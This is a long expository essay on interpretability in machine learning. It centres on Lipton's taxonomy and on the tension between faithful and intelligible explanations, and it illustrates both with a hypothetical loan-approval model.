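# Lipton's account of interpretability and the trade-off between faithful and intelligible explanations of AI

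## What it means to explain a model, and two standards for judging the explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which many researchers also call interpretability, is the branch of computer science that tries to show people how AI models reach their outputs. It is needed because banks, hospitals and courts use models whose workings even the builders cannot follow. People can judge an explanation by whether it accurately describes what the model does and by whether anyone can understand and use it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton warned that explanations added after training can be convincing but misleading. How far the two standards conflict, and when users can have both, is still disputed.

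### A model that decides on loans

A bank might use a model to approve or refuse loans. The model is a mathematical formula that turns facts about an applicant, such as income, debts, missed payments and ZIP code, into a decision. These facts are called features. Engineers choose the formula's general shape but leave some of its numbers, called weights or parameters, unset. A training procedure then produces the trained model by adjusting these numbers until the outputs match the records of past borrowers as closely as possible.

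The simplest kind of model is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the bank's model adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for every missed payment and 1 for every $10,000 of debt, and approves anyone who reaches 4 points. An applicant with an income of $50,000, two missed payments and $20,000 of debt gets 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 points, so the bank refuses her. With one missed payment, she would have had 5 points and got the loan. A clerk could check all this by hand.

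A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of yes-or-no questions. Has the applicant missed more than one payment? If so, does she earn over $80,000? Each answer leads to another question or to a decision, and a reader can trace one applicant's path through the tree.

A neural network also multiplies and adds, but it does so repeatedly, in layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero) and passes the result on. Even a modest network may have many thousands of weights. Engineers can print out every weight, but they still call the network a black box because income no longer has one weight of its own. Its influence runs through many units and changes with the values of the other features, so no single number in the printout corresponds to a reason.

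The philosopher Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), holds that even someone who inspected a network's training data, weights and structure would not understand its particular decisions. He bases this partly on the randomness that engineers introduce during training. This seems the weaker part of his case, because an ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input once training has fixed its weights. The number of steps in the computation is enough to prevent understanding even without randomness. Páez also notes that linear models and decision trees are not always readable, and that a fairly simple model can be opaque to someone without the right background.

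The bank can give several kinds of explanation to an applicant whom the network has turned down. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as the information that a model provides to its user, and finds three main kinds in the research literature. The first includes the surrogate model, a simple model such as a short decision tree that engineers train to imitate the network and show to people in its place. The second, feature attribution, gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. The third, example-based explanation, points to cases from the data, such as earlier applicants with a similar profile. One can add plain text to these three, such as the paragraph of reasons in a refusal letter.

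### Faithfulness, intelligibility and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Intelligibility is how well a given person can understand the explanation and use it for a purpose. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, regardless of whether it is faithful or the reader has understood it.

Suppose the network refused the applicant almost entirely because of her ZIP code. If the bank sent her the complete list of weights, the explanation would be as faithful as possible but useless to her. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were algorithmically correct.

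An explanation can also be intelligible without being plausible or faithful. If the bank falsely told the applicant that it refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday, she would understand the reason and know what to do about it, but she wouldn't believe it. Plausibility can likewise occur without the other two properties. A faulty program might produce a chart of forty colored bars, with scores to three decimal places that have nothing to do with the network. The applicant would accept the chart because it looks scientific, but she couldn't name one thing to change.

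The worst combination is an explanation that is easy to understand but false, as when the bank's letter attributes the refusal to her two missed payments. She finds this plausible, spends two years repairing her payment record, applies again from the same address and is refused again. If the bank had given the real reason, her ZIP code, she might well have doubted it, since people expect a bank to care about money rather than addresses.

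Of these properties, intelligibility depends most clearly on who is reading and why. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list of changes, each of which would alter the outcome. The scientist can tolerate a long list with some false leads, which expert knowledge will rule out, but does not want the explanation to miss a real discovery.

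### Why a convincing explanation is no evidence of a faithful one

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), criticized researchers on language-processing models for conflating plausibility and faithfulness. One of their examples is a program that learns from human-written reasons to write a reason for each decision. This training rewards text that resembles a human reason, whether or not the text reflects the model's computation. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because the judge acts on it.

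Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and would do better at their task, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. The same problem affects any study that measures only how well users perform.

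A common substitute for human judgment is fidelity, the rate at which a simple stand-in reproduces the model's outputs. If a five-question tree matches the bank's network on 95 of 100 applicants, its fidelity is 95 percent. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating fidelity as faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption could fail in a city where rich and poor live in separate districts. A tree that uses only income could match a network that uses only ZIP codes nearly every time, and so have high fidelity while giving the wrong reason for the network's decisions.

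They find two further assumptions behind other tests. The first is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only when its reasoning on them is similar. The second, which underlies many feature scores, is that each part of the input contributes to the output independently of the rest. A loan model violates the second assumption if it counts a missed payment more heavily against a poor applicant than against a rich one.

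Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it approximates the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Critics who look for a counterexample will therefore always find one and learn little from it. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. The bank's five-question tree, for example, might be faithful enough for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed.

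Their argument does not apply when the model is its own explanation, as with the three-term point score, because the explanation then leaves nothing out. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of this exception. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, and cite the attention mechanism, a component of language models. Researchers had taken it for a readable record of what influenced the model's output until later work cast doubt on that view.

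Faithfulness does not guarantee that readers draw the right conclusion, either. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied models with two parts, a selector that picks words from a text and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers had considered the highlighted words a faithful explanation by construction. But the selector could choose the answer itself and signal it to the predictor through the positions of the highlights, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess the model's decision from these positions alone, without the words. For one such model on film reviews, the program guessed correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor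 uses the signal, but it does show that readers cannot be sure the highlighted words are the reason for the decision.

### Why one standard is epistemic and the other pragmatic

An explanation of a model can be judged by epistemic standards, which concern knowledge and truth, and by pragmatic standards, which concern people and their purposes. The main epistemic standard is faithfulness, and the main pragmatic one is intelligibility. The terms "epistemic" and "pragmatic" come from an older argument about explanation in science.

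Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), observed that explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to that person, so an explanation that works for one person may fail for another. He called this the pragmatic sense of explanation and compared it with proof. An argument may convince a beginner but not a mathematician, yet mathematics needs a notion of proof that doesn't depend on the reader. Hempel wanted a notion of scientific explanation that was likewise independent of the audience. In his best-known model, an explanation is an argument in which the event follows logically from general laws and particular facts. The clerk's sum on the envelope fits this model, with the weights serving as the laws. A neural network's output follows from its weights just as strictly, but the derivation is too long for anyone to read in full.

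Hempel kept the pragmatic side of explanation out of his theory, though he did not belittle it. Páez reports that Hempel and Wesley Salmon, who looked for explanation in the causal structure of the world, both treated understanding as a psychological by-product. Hempel worried partly that a bad explanation can give people the pleasant feeling that they have understood. The letter about missed payments shows that this worry, which is about plausibility, is justified.

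Bas van Fraassen took nearly the opposite view. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and therefore relates a theory, a fact and a context. The context determines what the questioner wants to contrast with the fact. A loan applicant might ask, "Why did you refuse me, when my neighbor earns the same and got a loan?" or "Why did you refuse me this year, when you approved me last year?" These questions call for different answers, though both are about the same refusal by the same model. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies this approach to AI and suggests that different types of explanation suit different goals.

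Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen had set no limit on what counts as a relevant answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they showed that his account would let someone explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars, given a suitably invented relation of "astral influence." Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules out such relations, but then the limit comes mostly from science rather than from his theory. The limit is easier to state for the bank's network, because the applicant's interests determine which question she asks, but a true answer has to match what the network computed.

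The distinction between the two standards is also not sharp. Michael Friedman (1974) objected to leaving understanding to psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarizes his reply that understanding has a psychological element, but so does knowledge, which requires belief, and few people think knowledge is merely subjective. Many philosophers now see understanding as an epistemic accomplishment that is harder to achieve than knowledge of single facts, because it requires grasping how things are connected. Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from actual understanding, and in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009) he argued that science cannot achieve its epistemic aims without the pragmatic side of explanation.

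The bank example shows why this is persuasive. A loan officer who can tell what would happen if the applicant paid off half her debt knows something about the model that a colleague with only the printout does not, so intelligibility has given the officer knowledge. Faithfulness also has practical value, since an unfaithful explanation led the applicant to spend two years on the wrong problem. The labels therefore indicate only the main purpose each standard serves.

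Some writers use "epistemic" and "pragmatic" for a different contrast. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) places the scientific study of a model's internal mechanisms on an "epistemic level" and the checking of the model's recommendations on a "pragmatic level," where users may rely on certified outputs without understanding the model at all.

### Which standard rests on which

Researchers ask explanations to meet many other demands, from fairness to user satisfaction. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026), by computer scientists and philosophers in Saarbrücken and Cologne, sorts several dozen of them by the function each one serves:

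- epistemic: producing and justifying knowledge about the system;
- action-guiding: helping people to decide and intervene (the paper's introduction calls this function "pragmatic");
- protective: reducing harm and managing risk;
- psychological: shaping what people understand and experience;
- normative: supporting moral, legal and institutional justification.

One demand can serve several functions. Faithfulness, for example, may add to knowledge or help to build trust.

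The paper's main proposal is that some of these demands must be met before others make sense. Trust and accountability rely on more basic properties such as faithfulness. An auditor who wants to know who is responsible for the bank's refusals will learn little from letters that give the wrong reason. Trust in the paper's sense must be appropriate to the system, so it requires an accurate picture of that system. A smooth, false letter may produce plenty of trust, but not of this kind. Even an accurate picture may not be enough, since Páez argues that trust also depends on what people have at stake and how much risk they will bear.

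Subhash and colleagues based the ordering on a literature review and their own judgment. They say that other orderings are possible and that no one has yet tested theirs on a large scale. They also find that faithfulness is the better developed standard. Researchers can test it, for instance by altering the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Understandability still lacks a precise definition, so it is unclear how to measure it. Yet in their audit example understandability is also a precondition, since an auditor who cannot follow an explanation cannot use it to hold anyone to account. Accountability therefore requires both standards, but Subhash and colleagues note that the two often conflict, because an explanation that captures more accurately what the model does tends to take more effort to understand.

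## What Lipton found when he analysed the literature on interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed papers that proposed methods for explaining models and found that few of them defined "interpretable." He thought this could be either because everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or because the word had no settled meaning and claims that used it only looked scientific. His review pointed to the second explanation, because researchers wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons and used the word for quite different properties of models.

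Lipton first presented the paper at a workshop. In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, published a revised version that changed several remarks about whether explanations are correct. Both versions deal almost entirely with supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on past cases with known answers, as the bank does with its past borrowers. He chose this limit to examine the common claim that linear models are preferable to neural networks because people can interpret them.

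### Why people ask for interpretability

Engineers usually judge a supervised model by a score, such as the share of new cases it gets right, which they compute from only the model's outputs and the correct answers. If the score captured everything people cared about, they would have little reason to ask for interpretability as well. Lipton therefore inferred that people who ask for it have some goal that the score leaves out.

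Some goals are missing from a model's training objective because nobody can write them as a formula. A company that uses a model to choose employees wants productive staff, but it also wants to act ethically and legally. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that if anyone could express such goals mathematically, engineers might build them into the training objective and consider the problem solved. A model can also fall short of what people want from it because the world differs from the training data. For example, an online store adds new products, its customers' tastes change, and the model's own recommendations may change those tastes further.

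On this diagnosis, explanation is only one possible remedy. Lipton suggested that better training objectives could close part of the gap, though he doubted they would help much with fairness, where people struggle to define success.

### Five goals that interpretability is supposed to serve

Many papers said that people need interpretability to trust a model. Lipton asked what trust means. If it is confidence that the model predicts well, a good test record should be enough. If it is a feeling of ease, an explanation may produce that feeling without serving any other purpose. Trust could also mean confidence that the model will serve people's real goals. A police department might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to correct for racial bias in its data. Trust could also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control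 adds no errors if the model fails only on cases that people also get wrong, but human supervision is worth keeping if the model fails on cases that people find easy. The bank could check this last kind of trust without any explanation, by comparing the model's errors with those of its loan officers.

Researchers also hoped that interpreting models would help them learn about causal links, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer. But supervised models find associations, and an unmeasured factor may cause both of the things associated. Lipton thought interpretation might suggest hypotheses, which scientists would then have to test.

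The third goal, transferability, is that a model should keep working when conditions change. Lipton mentioned a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment. He also discussed credit scores, an example that suggests a model can become less accurate because people understand it. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability. But a borrower can improve one of the model's features, the debt ratio, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. This doesn't make the borrower any more able to repay, and if enough people do it, the score may stop predicting repayment.

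On informativeness, Lipton asked what information a model could give a human decision-maker beyond its output. He compared the model to an academic adviser who names one conference when a doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. Even if the choice is good, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model could be more informative by showing a doctor similar past cases, even if these revealed nothing about how the model works.

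The last goal is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and Lipton asked how anyone could be sure that such predictions do not discriminate by race. High accuracy offers little assurance. New European rules seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but he noted that nobody knew how such an explanation could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing." He added that people should be able to contest a decision. For that, the explanation would have to give reasons that someone could show to be false, and the institution would have to change the decision if they were. If a lender tells an applicant "You missed two payments", for example, she can use her bank statements to challenge that reason. Lipton found little published work on getting institutions to change decisions that were based on false reasons.

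### Three levels of transparency

Lipton divided the proposed ways of meeting these demands into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations concern what other information people can get from it. He considered transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts and its training procedure.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The bank's three-term point score easily meets this standard. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argued that human capacity is so limited that people's ideas of it could differ by several orders of magnitude at most. A decision tree with 1,000 questions is too big to take in at once, yet each applicant may have to answer only ten of them. Lipton therefore suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one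 on the work needed for a single prediction.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warned that such meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or a weakened immune system. If people in these groups get vaccinated more often and the model lacks those features, vaccination can appear to increase the risk of flu.

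Algorithmic transparency applies to training. For a linear model, the error forms a bowl-shaped surface, and mathematicians can prove that training will reach the single lowest point, even on data nobody has seen yet. When Lipton wrote, there was no such guarantee for neural networks, and researchers did not understand why training them worked well. A proof of this kind is useful to a bank that retrains its model every night without supervision, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it.

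### Four forms of post-hoc explanation

To illustrate text explanations, Lipton described a system with two models. One learned to choose actions in a game, and the other turned the first model's internal state into sentences about strategy. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Lipton warned that its sentences may not faithfully describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear." In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he added that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness," sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred.

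Visualization turns something inside the model into a picture. Researchers at Google repeatedly altered an image so that chosen units in an image-recognition network responded more strongly. Dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the network had learned from many pictures of animals. In the 2018 version, Lipton notes that researchers had no rigorous standard of correctness for visualizations either.

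Local explanations describe how a model behaves on one input and others close to it. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that would most affect the network's output if they changed slightly. Changing a single pixel may produce quite a different map, so Lipton cautioned that saliency maps could mislead people about what the model generally relies on. LIME, another local method, fits a simple linear model around one case.

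In explanation by example, the model reports the cases it treats as most similar to a new one. It might classify a tumor as malignant and show the doctor several other tumors that are close to it in the network's internal representation. Doctors also often cite case studies to support a treatment plan.

Lipton saw an advantage in all four forms, which is that engineers can apply them to an opaque model without making it less accurate.

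### Whether linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks

The first of the paper's four conclusions is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, because the comparison depends on which notion of interpretability one uses.

Suppose one bank has a linear model with 3,000 features that its engineers built from customers' records, such as the logarithm of the average balance in the third quarter multiplied by the number of open accounts. Another bank has a small network with three raw inputs (income, debts and missed payments), four hidden units and one output. For each applicant, the linear model requires 3,000 multiplications. The network requires sixteen (twelve between the inputs and the hidden units, and four between the hidden units and the output), plus some additions and four checks for negative numbers. At ten seconds per multiplication,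 a clerk would need more than eight hours to do the linear model's multiplications and less than three minutes to do the network's.

The network therefore does better on simulatability, while the linear model does better on algorithmic transparency because the proofs about training apply to it. Decomposability is harder to judge. The network's inputs are familiar quantities, but a hidden unit that adds 0.7 times income and subtracts 1.3 times debts has no obvious name. In the linear model, each weight has a simple role, but the feature it multiplies may mean nothing to anyone.

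Lipton wrote that the choice between linear and deep models often involves a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability, because deep networks can work from raw features, while linear models need engineered ones to compete. This is generous to networks, since his definition of decomposability requires the inputs, parameters and calculations all to have intuitive meanings, and in a network usually only the inputs do.

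His evidence came from a study he co-wrote, *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016), which predicted 128 diagnoses from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit. The records contained 13 measured variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, received the hourly measurements and a marker for each missing value. It scored 0.873, where 1 is perfect and guessing based on how common each diagnosis is scores 0.713. Logistic regression scored at most 0.824 on the raw measurements. With 1,040 hand-built features it reached 0.847, closing a little under half of the gap with the network.

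Lipton and colleagues tried to keep the features for missing data simple and intuitive, and the others were ordinary summaries such as maximums and averages. The linear model lost decomposability largely because it had so many features and they overlapped. For each variable, they included the first value, the last value and the difference between them. Suppose the best prediction adds 2 points for every unit of the last heart rate and ignores the first. The weights on the three features could then be 0, 2 and 0, or 1, 1 and 1, or 5, −3 and 5, and the model would give the same output for every patient. A doctor who saw the −3 might conclude that a high final heart rate lowers the predicted risk, when in fact it raises the risk. The study's training method settled on one set by penalizing large weights, but this cannot give each weight a medical meaning.

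The case does not show that the network was easier to understand. Based on the published layer sizes, it had more than 200,000 weights and reused most of them at every hour of a patient's stay, which is too much calculation for anyone to work through by hand.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested simulatability on people. The users could follow decision trees and logistic regression but not neural networks, and they consistently failed on the largest networks. The results suggest that people struggle with more than about 100 operations. However, the study included no tree or linear model as large as those networks, so the users may have failed because of either the number of operations or the type of model. The results support the popular view for models of the sizes tested, but they do not refute Lipton, whose argument requires comparing a large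 linear model with a small network. The small network above takes fewer than 40 operations, and the 3,000-feature model takes about 6,000.

### The other three conclusions

Lipton also concludes that anyone who claims interpretability should say which kind. If a model is transparent in some sense, its makers can show this directly. If they offer post-hoc explanations, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

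Naming the kind of interpretability is not enough, because later papers use Lipton's terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by his three levels but defines algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output, whereas Lipton meant the training procedure. Under the newer definition, a huge network might count as algorithmically transparent once its owner published the weights. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) treats the levels as a hierarchy that runs from simulatability through decomposability to algorithmic transparency, with each level including the one before. The linear model with 3,000 features is a counterexample, since it has algorithmic transparency but lacks simulatability.

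The third conclusion is that transparency may conflict with the broader aims of AI. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match people on complex tasks. A transparent model might win doctors' trust but lead to worse health care than a more accurate model would. Lipton advised people who give up accuracy for transparency to make sure they are not just giving in to an institution's prejudice against new methods.

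Researchers disagree about how often anyone has to give up accuracy. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, report that the trade-off need not occur in practice. They also observe that many companies lack the expertise to build a custom interpretable model, and so choose between a basic one that cannot compete and an advanced off-the-shelf network. These companies face the trade-off even if a specialist could avoid it. The trade-off can also be fairly small, as the difference of 0.026 in the intensive care study shows.

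For language models with trillions of parameters, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the only likely path to complete transparency is to use models to interpret earlier models. Even if this worked, it would not give people simulatability, because they would be relying on another model's account.

Lipton's fourth conclusion is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers optimize them to satisfy subjective demands. Suppose the bank tries two versions of its refusal letter each month and keeps the one that draws fewer complaints. Applicants will find the letters more and more acceptable, although nobody has compared them with what the network computes. The bank can end up with a convincing but false explanation without anyone intending to deceive. Lipton pointed to a human precedent in hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists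 had found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Cynthia Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), urging people to use interpretable models instead. Lipton's warning is conditional and applies most strongly to explanations that developers train or select for their appeal. A saliency map computed from a fixed formula is less at risk, though researchers may still prefer the formula whose pictures look most sensible.

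### How Lipton's categories relate to the two standards

Lipton clearly separates a correct explanation from one that merely satisfies its reader, both in his question about proof and in his warning about text. However, he does not use the labels "epistemic" and "pragmatic" or define a measure of faithfulness. He uses "intelligibility" to mean decomposability, which is narrower than the pragmatic standard.

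Most of Lipton's categories don't fit a neat division in which transparency corresponds to the epistemic standard and post-hoc explanation to the pragmatic one.

| Lipton's category | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Both | Confidence in performance needs evidence; a feeling of ease depends on the person |
| Causality | Epistemic | It concerns truth, though truth about the world and not about the model |
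| Transferability | Epistemic | People must know what the model relies on to foresee where it will fail |
| Informativeness | Pragmatic | The information has to help a particular decision-maker |
| Fair and ethical decisions | Both | The stated reasons must be correct, and people must be able to contest them |
| Simulatability | Both | The model is its own explanation, but "reasonable time" depends on the reader |
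| Decomposability | Both | The parts belong to the model, but what is intuitive depends on the reader |
| Algorithmic transparency | Epistemic | A proof about training holds whether or not users can follow it |
| Text | Mainly pragmatic | Sentences are easy to read, but may not match the model's computation |
| Visualization | Mainly pragmatic | A picture helps people explore the model, but they may misread it |
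| Local explanation | Both | It can come from the model's own calculation, but it simplifies by covering one case |
| Example | Both | The model determines which cases are similar, but the reader must guess why |

A faithful explanation can still leave people with a false belief about what causes what in the world. If the bank correctly reports that its network relies on ZIP codes, people may conclude that living in a certain district causes borrowers to default, which the explanation does not show.

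Simulatability illustrates how an explanation can meet one of the two standards without the other, and how it can sometimes meet both. The weights of the 3,000-feature model are a perfectly faithful account of it, but they are not intelligible. If the bank keeps this model and shows applicants a five-feature imitation, the explanation is intelligible but less faithful. If the bank makes its decisions with the five-feature model instead, the explanation is both faithful and intelligible, though the decisions may be less accurate.

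### What the explanation is for

The title of Lipton's (2017) *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* comes from an imaginary researcher who argues that models must be interpretable because doctors will otherwise reject them. Lipton argued that this was too weak a foundation for a field of study. He found that researchers had developed techniques before asking what purpose an interpretation should serve and whether a supervised model could serve it. Sometimes their only evidence that a model was interpretable was an appealing picture.

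Lipton used automated lending as his example. If customers wanted the decision-maker to understand what a loan is, no explanation technique could help, because a supervised model has no such understanding. Replacing a neural network with a linear model would not help either, because a linear model is equally unable to tell an essential correlation from a spurious one. Lipton concluded that researchers should find out what doctors, borrowers and others want. His complaint that few had asked is an informed impression, based on his own experience of the field rather than a survey.

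The philosopher Maya Krishnan took the argument further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that interpretability is often only a means to some other end, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that people should discuss those ends directly. For example, a bank that wants to avoid discrimination could compare refusal rates between groups without explaining individual decisions. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money in daily life. Their reply has some force, because a bank can compare only the groups it has thought of, whereas an explanation may reveal a bias that nobody expected.

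In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote applies the same approach to medicine. He argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep a model from working reliably on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with it.

### Human explanations and machine explanations

Lipton observed that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can work through the calculations in a loan officer's brain. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. This exposes a contradiction in how people talk about interpretability. Humans aren't interpretable if interpretability requires a visible mechanism, but if giving reasons is enough, a black box with suitable post-hoc explanations might be interpretable too.

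In 2017, Lipton rejected some critics' conclusion that it is unfair to demand explanations from machines. He noted that everyone at the conference he was addressing could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected this to lead to a trip to California. Such explanations draw on knowledge of how society and the physical world work. He also doubted that the critics themselves ever stopped asking other people for reasons. He wrote that the answers for a human decision-maker are "nearly opposite" to those for a linear model, which is simple, can perhaps give verbal explanations with the help of added techniques, and cannot explain which things in the world its predictions depend on.

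Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, draws a more favorable lesson for machines. He cites studies in which experts' patterns of attention often differed from the reasoning they reported. People still accept expert judgments because experts have proved reliable, and Oh thinks reliability can justify post-hoc explanations of scientific models in the same way. But a doctor's record of correct diagnoses supports her next diagnosis without showing that her account of how she reached it is true. Oh partly answers this objection by requiring scientists to test what an explanation suggests against the phenomenon. He also excludes methods that do no better than chance. Unlike a scientist who studies proteins, a refused loan applicant usually cannot run such tests.

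Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, from normative reasons, which would justify the act. They argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. The bank's letter is an example, because two missed payments might well justify a refusal, even though the ZIP code produced it. The admissions officers who spoke of leadership did much the same, so people have this fault too.

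### Criticism of the taxonomy

Lipton conceded in 2016 that his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation "is not absolute." Researchers use some post-hoc techniques to try to uncover what a model's parameters do, which is an aim of transparency. The 2018 version omits this remark, but later research has made it more relevant. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network for the parts responsible for a particular job, such as copying text, to learn how the model works. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) likewise presents the two categories as interconnected.

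Others extended or replaced the list. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) kept Lipton's levels and his four post-hoc forms, and added feature relevance and explanation by simplification, which includes surrogate models. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes classifying interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it. This would separate, for instance, using the network's weights to explain one refusal from using the training data to explain the weights.

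Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, object that Lipton showed "interpretability" to be ill-defined without giving a workable definition. They define interpretation as something a person does to an existing explanation to get a more understandable one. On this view, the full list of weights would already explain the bank's refusal, and a short summary would interpret that explanation. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction arbitrary, because engineers usually want to understand a model and have no prior explanation to interpret. Lipton could also answer that a single definition would favor one of the meanings he found and leave the others unexamined.

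Madsen and colleagues think the field has split into two camps along Lipton's distinction between designing a model for explanation and explaining it afterwards, and that neither camp has secured faithfulness. Models described as inherently interpretable are often only partly so. One type of language model answers a question by calling a readable sequence of modules, such as "find," "filter" and "find the largest number," but each module is itself a black box that may not do what its name suggests. They recommend other approaches, such as designing a model so that researchers can easily measure the faithfulness of its explanations, or training it so that later explanations become faithful. Their criticism applies more to the two camps than to Lipton, since he never said that a developer must choose only one camp's approach.

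His restriction to supervised learning is a more serious limit today. His diagnosis applies to models scored against correct answers, such as a loan model, but chatbots often have no such score. Lipton suggested extending the analysis to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. He expected the difficulty with goals like fairness to remain, because that method also needs a precise numerical objective.

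Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, question the assumption that transparent models are understandable and post-hoc explanations are suspect. They cite a study in which people looking at a diagram of a decision tree tended to pick the feature in the first question as the most important, which is not necessarily right. The diagram misled them even though it was completely faithful to the tree. A very large tree is transparent in principle but too big to understand, while an algorithm can extract from it a short rule that is exactly true of the tree.

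Sokol and Vogt make a similar point about counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the outcome. "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved you" is a post-hoc explanation, and the bank can verify it by running the model again, though it may not hold for the next applicant. Sokol and Vogt focus on where the information comes from. An explanation taken directly from the model can be truthful even if a separate algorithm produces it afterwards, but there is no guarantee that one taken from a stand-in is truthful. This is compatible with Lipton's warning, since he said only that post-hoc explanations can mislead. Even a truthful counterfactual can mislead if the applicant thinks the one change it mentions is the whole reason she was refused.

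## The philosophical dispute over explanations that are simpler than the model

Anyone who explains a neural network has to leave something out, and most explanations also get something wrong. For example, a five-question decision tree that approximates a bank's network would decide some applications differently from the network. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an explanation can still be good. Critics hold that a false account of a model misleads people, however helpful it seems. Defenders answer that physics teachers have long given students a false account of gases, and that it helps the students understand gases better.

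### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does. If the explanation matched a bank's black box completely, the bank could discard the black box and decide with the explanation instead. Banks keep their black boxes, so the match must be incomplete, and the explanation must be wrong about how the black box treats some applicants.

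She then argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and that people who cannot tell which applicants those are cannot rely on it for anyone. They therefore have no grounds for trusting the model either. Since people need such grounds in high-stakes decisions, she concludes that they should use models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

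The step about trust is weaker than it looks because the bank can run both models on the same applicant and see whether they agree. If the tree would have approved 100 of 1,000 refused applicants, the bank can identify those 100 and avoid sending them explanations based on the tree.

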